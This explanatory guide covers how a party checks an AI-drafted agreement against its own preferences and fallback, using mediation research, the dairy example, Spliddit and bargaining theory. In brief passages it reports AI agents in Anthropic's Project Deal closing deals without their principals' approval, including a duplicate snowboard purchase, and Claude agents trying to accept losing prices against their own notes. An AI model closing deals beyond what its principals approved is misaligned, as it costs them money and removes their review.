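# Checking an AI-proposed agreement against your own preferences and fallback

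## What is being compared: the proposal and the fallback

An AI-proposed agreement is a set of terms that an AI system drafts for two or more parties, each of which can refuse it. Each party, which may be a person, a company or a state, knows roughly what it wants and what it will do if the talks fail, but the others can only guess. To decide whether to sign, it compares what the deal is worth to it with what its best option without the deal is worth. The comparison is simple, and most of the work and most of the mistakes are in estimating the two values.

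MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes how the researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch classify the roles of AI in a negotiation. AI can sit in front of a party and bargain for it, beside the party as a coach, behind it to support its team, or between the parties as a mediator. A coach gives advice and leaves the terms to people, but an AI that bargains or mediates comes up with terms itself, and somebody has to check them.

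### Mediators and delegates

A human mediator is a neutral third party who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Much of this work happens in private. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professionals, 13 of whom described caucusing, or talking with each side separately. In a caucus, a party can admit things it would never admit in front of the other side, and the mediator can ask awkward questions, such as whether the party could really pay the sum it is offering. Human mediators generally avoid prescribing the solution, but two AI mediators now on sale write one. Each party then receives a finished set of terms from a system that also has the other side's private information.

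Adri is the AI mediator of Dyspute.ai, which handles small disputes over things like withheld deposits and missing refunds. According to MedAItion's *Meet Adri*, Adri first chats privately with each party about what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like. It then proposes a non-binding settlement before either side has made an offer. The parties vote to accept or reject it, and each can see the other's vote but not the comments the other gave Adri in confidence. Renee Jackson, the founder, says Adri does no legal analysis and does not estimate how a case would go in a particular jurisdiction. For a tenant whose landlord is withholding a deposit, the alternative to settling may well be small-claims court, so the tenant has to estimate the likely result there without Adri's help and compare it with the proposed settlement.

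Mediator.ai searches for an agreement that everybody is likely to accept. Its developer, who posts online as sanity, explained in *Show HN* that language models are bad at putting a number on a draft agreement but good at comparing two drafts. A model therefore interviews each party, and the service uses the preferences it collects to score candidate agreements. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly alters the drafts and keeps the better ones.

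Interviews of this kind reveal a fair amount about what a party wants. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a quarrel between roommates by talking for eight to ten minutes with either an automated mediator or a human one. The automated system's estimates of the students' preferences had an error 36% lower than the human mediators' estimates, but they were still imperfect. A deal that fits a mediator's estimate of a party's preferences may therefore not suit that party.

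A delegate is an AI agent that negotiates, or checks a deal, on behalf of one party. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, outlines a system that combines delegates with a mediator. Each party's delegate reads the relevant documents, asks about anything still unclear and builds a model of the party's preferences. The delegates then talk through a neutral mediating system, which a trusted third party runs and which can receive private information without leaking it. The mediator searches for deals that every party would think well of. If a delegate cannot confidently settle an important question, it asks its party. At the end, each delegate brings its party a proposal and explains the trade-offs and why getting more would be hard.

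Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist yet, that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve a person's real interests over their momentary satisfaction, and that a party will sometimes profit from misleading the mediator. This last problem weakens the check less than one might expect. If the other side exaggerates its demands, the mediator may propose less generous terms than it had to, but the party can still compare those terms with its own alternative, using its own numbers. The party has more trouble judging a proposal when the relevant facts are known only to the other side.

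Some AI delegates already close deals without a final check. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then haggled for them in an office marketplace for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without going back to the employees for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would probably have stopped the purchase if he had briefly reviewed it before it closed.

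The proposer can also be the other side's agent. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, recounts how Walmart began renegotiating 89 supplier contracts in 2022 through a chatbot built by Pactum. The chatbot asked for discounts for early payment, or for more time to pay. In return, it offered to replace Walmart's right to end a contract at once with a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers that took part. A supplier that refused presumably kept its old contract, so the fallback to compare with the offer was that contract, including the risk that Walmart would end it without warning.

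### The rule for accepting

Suppose a dairy can sell its milk to a wholesaler and earn 400,000 euros. A supermarket wants the milk too. An AI mediator hears both companies in private and proposes a supply contract under which the dairy earns 380,000 for certain, plus a bonus of 100,000 if the supermarket's sales pass a set threshold. The mediator puts the chance of that at 60%. The dairy cares only about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If it takes the mediator's forecast at face value, which it may have good reason not to do, the contract is worth

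380,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = 440,000 euros.

The wholesaler is the dairy's *fallback*, the best course open to it if it rejects the deal. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Only the best alternative counts: if the dairy could also make cheese and earn less, the cheese drops out of the comparison. What the fallback is worth to the party is its *fallback value*, or reservation value, here 400,000, and a deal worth less than that is a deal to refuse. The *gain* is the value of the deal minus the fallback value. For the dairy it comes to 40,000. In symbols, with u standing for whatever measure of worth the party uses, the party should

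accept if u(deal) > u(fallback).

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models negotiate, sets up the problem in the same way. An agreement is a list of contract terms, each party attaches a private utility to every possible list, and a party's fallback value is the payoff it can secure if talks fail. The paper also allows for deal breakers, terms that a party will not accept at any price, by giving any agreement that contains one a utility of minus infinity for that party.

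The rule depends only on the sign of the gain in u, which stays the same if a party doubles every utility or adds the same constant to all of them. Each party can therefore measure utility in euros, in points out of a hundred or on a scale of its own. The parties need not share a scale or show each other their numbers. This makes possible a *per-party check*, in which each party tests in private whether its own gain is positive and announces only yes or no.

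If every party says yes, and each has its numbers right, the deal lies in what negotiation texts call the zone of possible agreement, the set of agreements that all the parties prefer to walking away. The dairy's end of the zone begins at 400,000. The other end depends on what the supermarket would pay to get its milk elsewhere, which the dairy does not know and does not need to know for its own check. The zone can be empty. Zhu and colleagues screened models for their test partly with a property sale in which no price suited both sides, and kept only those that reliably walked away.

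Economists call a deal *individually rational* if it leaves every party at least as well off as its fallback. This includes a contract worth exactly 400,000 to the dairy, which the dairy has no reason either to sign or to refuse. The acceptance rule and the zone of possible agreement, however, both require a strict improvement.

A positive gain can be very small. In Anthropic's marketplace, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for 65 dollars when a stronger Claude model represented the seller, and for 38 dollars when a weaker one did. Someone who would otherwise have kept the bike in the garage might reasonably accept either price. The employees did not notice such differences. On a seven-point scale with the fairest score in the middle, they rated the weaker model's deals at 4.06 and the stronger model's at 4.05. Eidenmüller expects large companies to aim to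 give the other side slightly more than its fallback and keep nearly all the rest. A supermarket's offer of a contract worth 401,000 would pass the dairy's check even if the dairy could have got more.

The check also doesn't test for fairness. In the example Mediator.ai put on its home page, the two owners of a bakery, Maya and Daniel, had agreed to split the business equally. Maya later asked for 70%, and the system proposed 60/40. Commenters under sanity's post thought this was a poor deal for Daniel, who had been promised half. They may be right that it was unfair, but Daniel's own check compares 40% with whatever he would have if the talks broke down, so the promise counts only for what it would get him in that case. If he could enforce the original agreement, his fallback is half the bakery, and the proposal fails unless its other terms make up the difference. If refusing means the partnership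 collapses and its ovens are auctioned, 40% might be well above his fallback.

In laboratory studies, the instructions usually state the value of the fallback. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by an AI over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. The seller divided 100 points among these issues beforehand and could earn a bonus for achieving the ones that mattered most. An AI mediator saw both sides' points and could suggest trades, which it did significantly more often than the human mediators in a parallel group. Walking away scored zero, so any agreement that gave a seller even a few points scored better, yet some disputes still ended with somebody leaving. In one of them, with a human mediator, both sides had said they would accept a return of the item for a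 full refund, but they fell out over the reviews and an apology, and the seller declared that he or she did not negotiate with customers like this one. The seller may have made a mistake in anger, or refusing may have had a value that the points left out. Outside an experiment, a party has to work out for itself what would happen if it refused and how much it would mind that outcome.

### Better off when?

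"Better off" does not specify when one judges. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six meanings of efficiency when people have private information. The meanings differ in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare and in whether one allows for their incentives to conceal what they know. Economists use the same stages, called *ex ante*, *interim* and *ex post*, to judge whether a party gains.

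*Ex ante* means before the party knows its own circumstances. Suppose that in winter the dairy thinks the wholesaler is equally likely to pay 400,000 or, if a competing dairy closes, 460,000. Promising then to take the supermarket's contract in spring, whatever the wholesaler pays, looks worthwhile because the contract is worth 440,000 and the average fallback is 430,000. By spring the dairy knows what the wholesaler will pay. If that is 460,000, keeping the promise costs the dairy 20,000. A company takes a similar risk when it tells a delegate to close deals without asking.

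*Interim* means at signing, when the party knows its circumstances but not what will happen next. The party applies the acceptance rule then, because it can still refuse. It uses the probabilities it can justify with the information it has at that point.

*Ex post* means after events have played out. In the textbook version, what comes to light at this stage is the other parties' private information. The supermarket's sales figures play the same part in the dairy's arithmetic:

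| Supermarket's sales | Chance at signing | Dairy earns from the contract | Dairy would have earned from the wholesaler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the threshold | 60% | 480,000 | 400,000 | +80,000 |
| Fall short | 40% | 380,000 | 400,000 | −20,000 |

Weighting the two differences by their probabilities gives 48,000 − 8,000 = 40,000, the gain the dairy calculated when it signed. No row of the table has a gain of 40,000, because the dairy will end up either well ahead or somewhat behind. Even if the 60% is exactly right, the dairy has a 40% chance of earning less than the wholesaler would have paid.

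So a deal can pass at signing and lose money later although nobody made a mistake. If the dairy signed ten contracts like this one, with unrelated thresholds, it should expect about four of them to disappoint and still expect to finish about 400,000 ahead in total. A single missed threshold is therefore weak evidence about the check, and a manager who finds 380,000 in the accounts at the end of the year can't conclude from that alone that the check failed. Nor does a good result justify a careless check. Whether the dairy judged well depends on whether the numbers it used were reasonable given what it knew at signing.

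The three standards are ordered by strictness. A deal that leaves the party no worse off however events turn out also leaves it no worse off on average at signing. A deal that leaves the party no worse off on average at signing, whatever its circumstances then, also leaves it no worse off on average beforehand. Both implications hold because an average of gains that are all zero or more is itself zero or more. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the table shows for the first and the winter promise shows for the second.

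A party can ask for the strictest standard. A contract that pays the dairy a guaranteed 400,000, plus a bonus of about 66,700 at the same 60% chance, also has an expected value of 440,000, and it never leaves the dairy worse off than selling to the wholesaler. The two contracts are equally good for a dairy that cares only about expected value. A dairy with a loan repayment to meet might strongly prefer one of them, and would need a score that reflected that preference.

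Timing also limits how much a party can rely on a proposer's assurances. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of an arrangement that is efficient even after allowing for people's incentives to hide information, yet everyone it applies to may vote to reject it. An AI mediator might be right that its proposal is efficient in a sense like this, but each party still has to ask whether it gains, given what it knows when it signs.

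### The steps of the check

Checking a finished deal usually costs much less than finding one, but the acceptance rule is only as good as the numbers that go into it. A party that wants to rely on the result goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the fallback. The dairy needs to know whether the wholesaler's 400,000 is a firm offer or a hopeful memory of last year's price.
2. Write down its preferences in a form that can give any proposal a score, preferably before seeing the proposal.
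3. Work out what the terms do, clause by clause, and pick out any whose value nobody could feasibly compute.
4. Price the conditional payments, such as the dairy's bonus, without relying on the proposer's forecast.
5. Discount the presentation, so that the same terms get the same verdict however the proposer words them.
6. Allow for how the proposer selected the deal, since a search for terms that pass a check can also find terms that exploit the check's errors.

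A party that delegates some of this work has to decide how far to trust the delegate's answer. If the party is a company or a state, the people inside it may disagree about what counts as a gain, and they have to settle whose preferences go into step 2.

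## When checking a deal is cheaper than finding one

A party that can test a proposal for itself doesn't have to trust whoever made it. If the dairy knows what each clause is worth to it and what the wholesaler would pay, it can calculate its gain from the supermarket contract in the same way whether the mediator is honest, careless or secretly working for the supermarket. A bad mediator may waste the dairy's time or miss a good contract, but it cannot trick the dairy into accepting one worth less than 400,000 euros if the dairy's figures are correct.

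The check would be of little use if it took as much work as the search, but usually it takes far less. Suppose the contract covers ten issues, such as price, volume, delivery days and length, with five options for each. The number of different packages is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

Someone who read one package a second without a break would need 113 days to read them all. To check one package, the dairy needs a table of 50 entries giving the value of each option. It looks up the ten options in the package, adds their values and compares the sum with the value of its fallback. An eleventh issue would multiply the number of packages by five but add only one look-up to the check.

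The search is sometimes easier than the count suggests. A program that held both companies' tables, in euros, could find the package with the highest combined worth by picking the best option for each issue separately. In practice nobody starts with both tables, and the terms interact. Daily collection, for example, is worth more to the dairy if the volume is large. An interaction like this adds only a few entries to the dairy's table, but it can mean that the program can no longer settle each issue separately. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes negotiation tools that might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of agreements before proposing one. The people who receive the proposal would not have to repeat that work.

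### What a cheap check requires

Ten look-ups and a sum settle the question only under five conditions. Each can fail at one of the steps of the check:

| Condition | How it could fail for the dairy | Step at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The document lists all the terms | A clause refers to delivery rules that the supermarket can rewrite later | 3, working out what the terms do |
| The party can value each term | The dairy has never considered what a promise not to supply rival shops would cost it | 2, writing down preferences, or 3 if nobody could feasibly compute the value |
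| The party knows its fallback | The 400,000 is last year's price | 1, estimating the fallback |
| No payoff hangs on a disputed forecast | The contract is worth 440,000 if the chance of the bonus is 60%, and 390,000 if it is 10% | 4, pricing conditional payments |
| Refusing costs nothing | The wholesaler buys from someone else while the dairy is negotiating | 1, since the fallback is whatever remains after a refusal |

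The last condition is often the easiest to fix. If turning down the supermarket would cost the dairy 5,000 euros in milk that spoils before the wholesaler collects it, the dairy lowers its fallback value to 395,000 euros and continues the check. A missing term is worse, because the party may not know it is missing.

Steps 5 and 6, on presentation and selection, deal with errors that can occur even when all five conditions seem to hold.

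### Spliddit: a guarantee each user can verify

Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jonathan Goldman, then a student there, launched the non-profit website Spliddit in November 2014. It computes fair ways to divide rent, goods, chores, taxi fares and the credit for joint work. Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*, counted more than 100,000 users and 35,000 solved cases in the site's first two and a half years.

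To share out a flat, each roommate divides the total rent among the rooms according to what the rooms are worth to him or her. An algorithm then assigns the rooms and sets their rents so that nobody would rather have another room at that room's rent. Economists call such a division *envy-free*. Spliddit also shows each user why the guarantee holds in his or her own case. Procaccia (2019), in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, gives an example with these figures, in dollars:

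| Room | Worth to this user | Rent | Worth minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master bedroom (the user's own) | 535 | 290 | +245 |
| Basement | 64 | 554 | −490 |
| 2nd floor | 401 | 156 | +245 |

The user can confirm the result with three subtractions, without understanding the algorithm or seeing what the roommates entered. The last column always adds up to zero because the user's valuations and the rents have the same total. Its largest number therefore can't be negative, so nobody pays more for a room than they said it was worth. This check doesn't compare the result with the fallback, however. A roommate who could rent a studio nearby on better terms should move out, even if the division is envy-free.

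The gap between searching and checking is wider when people divide an inheritance. Each heir spreads 1,000 points over the items, and Spliddit looks for the division that maximizes the product of the heirs' point totals. Procaccia, Shah and Wang, with three colleagues, proved that for items nobody can split, this division is *envy-free up to one good*. An heir may prefer someone else's share, but not once a single item is removed from it. Finding the division is computationally hard. The largest case that *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (2018) mentions had ten siblings and roughly 1,400 items, which the siblings could have divided in 10¹⁴⁰⁰ ways. A sibling could check the guarantee in an afternoon. They would look up their own points for about 1,400 items and add them into ten totals, one for each share. Then they would compare their own total with each of the other nine,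 after removing the item they value most from that share.

People who look at results can catch problems that the designers missed. Shah recalls a user who tried the inheritance tool on a simple case and got a division that seemed plainly unfair. That complaint led to the research behind the present method, which Spliddit adopted in May 2016. However, the explanation only lets users check the division against the numbers they typed in. A user who never really thought about the basement may find all three subtractions correct and still be unhappy upstairs.

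Some guarantees are much harder for a participant to verify. Users of RoboVote, a group-decision website from some of the same researchers, might read that voters put at most 2.4 pairs of options in the wrong order on average, so the winner beats all but at most one other option in the objectively correct ranking. A voter cannot confirm this from their own ballot. Procaccia reports that some people who used RoboVote for important decisions, such as choosing papers for an award, wrote to ask for more explanation. He believes that Spliddit's explanations make users more likely to accept its solutions, though he says his evidence is anecdotal.

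### A mediator whose proposals both sides can refuse

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested an AI mediator under conditions that suit the check almost perfectly. Two AI agents, A and B, each held several units of one resource and a single unit of another. Each agent placed a higher value on the resource that the other had in abundance, and each knew exactly what a unit of either was worth to it. Suppose an agent values X at 30 and Y at 70, and a proposal has it give up three X for two Y. Its gain is

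2 × 70 − 3 × 30 = 50.

Without a trade, both agents kept what they had and gained zero, so neither had to estimate a fallback or forecast anything.

Erdogan and colleagues tested four language models on the same 30 markets under two procedures. In direct negotiation, A and B exchanged up to eight messages, each trying to maximise its own gain. In the mediated version, a third instance of the same model, instructed to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade. Each agent accepted or rejected it in private, and the trade went ahead only if both accepted.

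The experimenters also varied how much the models knew about the values. With the least information, each agent knew only its own values. With coarse information, it also knew which resource the other agent preferred, and with full information, it knew the other agent's exact values. The mediator received whatever value information the condition allowed.

When the mediator had full information, its proposals came close to the largest total gain possible. When it had the least information, or only coarse information, direct negotiation did better. Erdogan and colleagues explain that negotiating agents can learn about each other from offers and replies, while the mediator had to make its one proposal with what it knew at the start. The agents could refuse a bad trade, but this didn't give the mediator the information it needed to propose a better one.

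When the agents bargained directly, all four models achieved a higher total gain with coarse information than with full information, which included exact values. This may be because full information led B to make more counteroffers that enlarged its own share at the expense of the total. In the main part of the study, in the markets that gave B the most room to do this, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation with full information, compared with 0.63 with coarse information. With full information, B's gain was higher by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and A's was lower by 22.5.

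The two procedures differed not only in who received the information but also in the models' goals, prompts and chances to talk, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of giving a mediator exact values. It does suggest that a one-shot proposal is a poor substitute for talking when the mediator knows little.

Even a one-line check can go wrong. In another part of the study, two agents bargained over the price of a single item, and each knew what the item was worth to it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 8 of the 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 of the 90 with coarse information, and none with full information. One buyer that valued the item at 41.4 accepted a price of 55 after working out in its private notes that it would lose 13.6 and should reject. In 11 of the 13 cases, the agent had written in its notes that it should reject. The experimenters'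 software blocked all 13 trades.

### What two acceptances leave open

If both parties accept a deal and have their numbers right, each can expect to gain, but the deal may still be far from the best available. Erdogan and colleagues describe one market in which two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with the least information swapped one unit of each resource. With coarse information, they swapped two of each. Both trades pass both agents' checks, but the second produced twice the total gain.

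With little extra work, the dairy could also check the forty other packages that differ from the proposed contract in just one of the ten issues. It can use its table to see which of them it would prefer to the proposal, but not which of them the supermarket would sign.

A deal can also be unfair even if both sides accept it. In the single-item bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 1, with 1 for an equal division of the gains. With six messages to bargain in, pairs of xAI's Grok 4.7 reached agreement 80% of the time when they had coarse information and 100% of the time when they had full information, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A division of about 96 to 4 would score 0.17 and still pass both checks.

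A stricter private check can establish more. If every roommate on Spliddit confirms that he or she would not prefer another room at its rent, then no other assignment of the rooms has a higher total worth. If the roommates swap rooms in any way while each room's rent stays the same, worth minus rent doesn't go up for any of them, so the sum doesn't go up either. The total rent is unchanged, so the total worth of the rooms to their occupants cannot have risen. The fallback check doesn't establish this, because each party compares the proposal only with walking away.

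### Deals lost to private information

The mediator in the experiment did so well with full information partly because the experimenters gave it the true values. If a mediator has to ask the parties for their values, they have a reason to misstate them. If the dairy falsely claims that the wholesaler pays 430,000 euros, the dairy may get a better contract, or the mediator may conclude that no contract suits both companies.

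Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no procedure can avoid losing some worthwhile deals in this way. They considered a seller with one object, worth *s* to the seller and *b* to a buyer. Each knows his or her own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw. One would like a procedure with four properties:

- Each party does best by reporting its value honestly, provided the other does too.
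- Each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by not trading. This is individual rationality at the interim stage.
- No outsider has to put in money.
- The object changes hands whenever *b* is greater than *s*.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out having all four when the possible values fill two overlapping ranges. It also applies to procedures in which the parties would shade their values, because a mediator could take honest reports and shade them in the same way, with the same outcome. The theorem therefore covers haggling as well as mediation by a person or an AI, as long as the parties act rationally and the mediator knows only what they report.

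Take the case where both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer values the object more than the seller half of the time, and then by 1/3 on average. The full gains from trade are

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

A buyer with a high value can always pretend to have a lower one, so a procedure that elicits honest reports has to leave that buyer enough profit that lying gains nothing. The same is true of a seller with a low value, who can pretend to have a higher one. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the trades can cover both sides' profits only if the two values differ by at least 1/2 on average when a trade takes place. If the object changed hands whenever the buyer's value *b* exceeded the seller's value *s*, the average difference would be 1/3, which is too little. An outsider would have to add a subsidy of 1/6, as much as the trades themselves are worth.

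The best procedure without a subsidy trades only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. This happens 9/32 of the time, and the average difference is then exactly 1/2, which gives gains of

9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64,

or about 84% of 1/6. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the trades it loses are the small ones.

An ordinary bargaining game reaches this limit. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite cite, a seller with a value of *s* asks for ⅔*s* + 1/4 and a buyer with a value of *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them a total of 0.2.

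A mediator can also propose one price without asking for the parties' reports, and each party privately accepts or rejects it. Neither party can gain by lying, because its answer doesn't affect the price. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate the result for a price of 1/2 in the same example. The parties trade a quarter of the time and gain 1/8 overall, or 75% of the full gains. Proposing a price and letting each party check it privately therefore comes within about nine percentage points of the best possible procedure.

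The 84% figure is specific to this example. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the two values are independent, the best procedure always captures at least half of the full gains, and that for some distributions it can capture barely more than half. Researchers previously knew only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74%. In a few special cases, a procedure can capture all the gains. For example, if the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

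McKelvey and Page (2000) found in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that, in a related class of bargaining problems, the most efficient procedure always favours the status quo. Forethought attributes the temptation to mislead an AI mediator to theorems like these, and hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps or the parties can't easily tell when it would. A mediator that could confirm the wholesaler's offer from the dairy's correspondence would avoid part of the problem because it wouldn't have to take the dairy's word for it.

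The theorem concerns deals that never happen, so it gives the dairy no reason to doubt a gain it has checked. But if the mediator proposes nothing, the two companies may have missed a contract worth signing, most likely one with a small gain to share.

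## Estimating the fallback

The value of the fallback is often the hardest number for the dairy to estimate in its check, because it has to forecast what would happen if it refused the contract, whereas the contract's terms are written down.

### From a list of alternatives to one figure

A party begins by listing what it could do if it said no. The dairy might sell to the wholesaler, sell to an exporter, make cheese, or wait for a better proposal. Next to each alternative, the dairy notes the evidence for it, such as a written offer and its expiry date.

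It then works out what each alternative is worth after cost, delay and risk. Suppose the wholesaler has offered 425,000 euros:

| Item | Euros |
|---|---|
| Wholesaler's price | 425,000 |
| Transport, at the dairy's expense | −12,000 |
| Interest, because the wholesaler pays late | −4,500 |
| 2% chance that the wholesaler never pays | −8,500 |
| **Worth to the dairy** | **400,000** |

An exporter's offer of 440,000 ranks second despite its higher price because it leaves the dairy with 50,000 in costs. The dairy has to make the same deductions from the supermarket's payments, or it will be comparing a net figure with a gross one.

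The deductions can swallow most of the value when the alternative is a lawsuit. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, studied the Mexico City labour court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. More than half of the workers who won a judgment could not collect anything. Over a third of the cases filed between 2009 and 2012 were still open in early 2016. Private lawyers typically charged about 2,000 pesos to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. Imagine a worker with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 pesos and a 50% chance of collecting after a win, who would wait three years and regards 110 pesos next year as equal to 100 today. The lawsuit is worth

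100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ 1.1³ − 2,000 ≈ 11,000 pesos.

If the employer offers 15,000 before the worker has hired a lawyer, the worker should take it.

When a party has several alternatives, the highest of its rough estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three alternatives are each actually worth 400,000 euros, and the dairy's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40,000 euros. About two thirds of the errors are then smaller than 40,000 euros in either direction, and the highest of the three estimates averages about 434,000 euros. The dairy can remove the problem by getting a firm quote for the alternative with the highest estimate.

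Before it opens the proposal, the dairy should write down its figure, a plausible range and the date. It should also note any assumption that other people could upset. For example, it may have assumed that neighbouring dairies won't sign with the supermarket. If they did, the wholesaler would be short of milk. If the dairy later learns something new, such as a revised price list, it can change the figure and record why. Without a written figure, a manager who likes the supermarket's contract can easily talk himself into a lower opinion of the wholesaler.

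### How an error flips the verdict

The gain from an agreement is often a small difference between two large numbers. The dairy's gain of 40,000 is a tenth of its fallback value, so if it overvalues the wholesaler by more than 10%, it will refuse the contract even if it has valued every clause correctly. In general, a party reaches the wrong verdict when it overestimates its fallback by more than the true gain or underestimates it by more than the true loss.

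| | Estimated fallback | True fallback | Value of contract | What the dairy does | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated fallback | 450,000 | 400,000 | 440,000 | Refuses a good deal | 40,000 |
| Underrated fallback | 370,000 | 400,000 | 385,000 | Signs a bad deal | 15,000 |

A party is much more likely to notice that it overrated its fallback than that it underrated it. If the dairy refuses the contract and then earns 400,000 from the wholesaler, it can see what it gave up. If it signs a bad contract, it may never learn what the wholesaler would have paid. A party that learns only from the mistakes it can see may lower its estimate of its fallback year after year and start to accept bad deals.

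### Rejected settlement offers

Lawsuits offer a rare chance to measure the first kind of mistake, because a trial shows what a party got by refusing to settle. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 California civil cases, reported between November 2002 and December 2005, in which settlement talks had failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator had decided the case. The study compared the result with the last offer each side had turned down, and counted a "decision error" if the result was no better for that side than the offer.

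| | Share of cases | Mean cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff erred | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| Defendant erred | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |
| Neither erred | 14.5% | – |

Plaintiffs erred more often, but defendants' errors cost much more. The expected cost of error per case was $277,300 for defendants and $26,400 for plaintiffs. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern and attributed it to loss framing, which makes people more willing to gamble when they see their options as losses. Every party in the sample had a lawyer.

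The error rates are based on how each case turned out, which the parties couldn't know when they decided. In medical malpractice cases, plaintiffs erred 81% of the time. Yet the average award across all those cases, including the many in which the plaintiff got nothing, was $234,800, while the average last offer was only $31,280. Someone who refuses $31,000 for a one-in-five chance of a far larger sum will usually regret it, but may still have made a good decision.

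The same is true of the sample as a whole, where the average award of about $536,000 fell between defendants' average last offer, about $112,000, and plaintiffs' average last demand, about $667,000. Before paying its own legal fees, each side as a group did better than if it had accepted the other's last proposal. Both could have saved the fees by settling between the two.

The sample also leaves out everyone who settled, because there is no verdict to compare with their settlement. It therefore includes no plaintiffs who settled for too little, and it probably includes unusually many parties who overestimated their chances. The study shows how often people did worse at trial than the offer they refused, and by how much, but not how often people in general misjudge their fallbacks.

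Experience in settling cases seems to help a little. Kiser and colleagues looked at 369 other cases in which one side's lawyer also worked as a mediator. Neither side erred in 21.1% of them, compared with 14.5% in the main sample.

### Why both sides expect to win

An experiment can separate bias from bad luck. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of MBA students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each student first guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and accurate guesses earned a reward. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560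 applied.

Participants got their roles at random, so the two groups should have made similar guesses. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 higher than defendants on average. This tendency to read the evidence in one's own favour is called *self-serving bias*. Across both versions, the average gap was $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in those that didn't.

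In the other version, the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed. The gap shrank to $4,676, and the share of pairs that settled rose from 65% to 96%. In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

The experiment was small, and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also describe the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and trace it to people evaluating information selectively. Training doesn't remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who tested 468 American law students, note that earlier studies found overconfidence and self-serving judgments in practising lawyers too.

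Before it settles on 400,000, the dairy should list the reasons why the wholesaler might pay less and the reasons why it might pay more. Listing only the reasons for a lower price can correct an overestimate of the fallback, but it would make an underestimate worse. Agreement between two parties doesn't prove that either is right, since both can agree on the wrong figure.

### AI forecasts of court cases

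Someone whose fallback is a lawsuit could use a statistical model to get a less partisan estimate of how it would turn out. Sadka and colleagues tried this with workers' lawsuits in Mexico City, where both sides were so optimistic that their stated chances of winning added up to far more than 100%. They trained models on 5,000 concluded cases and gave randomly chosen parties a prediction for their own case. This nearly doubled the settlement rate, and the typical plaintiff ended up with a better payout. But the predictions worked only if the worker attended the hearing. Even 42 months later, they had no effect in cases where only the lawyer had come, which suggests that the lawyers didn't pass the information on.

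The predictions helped because they were more accurate than the workers' own beliefs, which were easy to improve on. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a forecast can get, using 102,721 civil cases from 12 American states. A language model extracted the facts from each filing, and a statistical model then estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The statistical model used only what was on record at the time, and the researchers tested it on cases later than the ones it was trained on.

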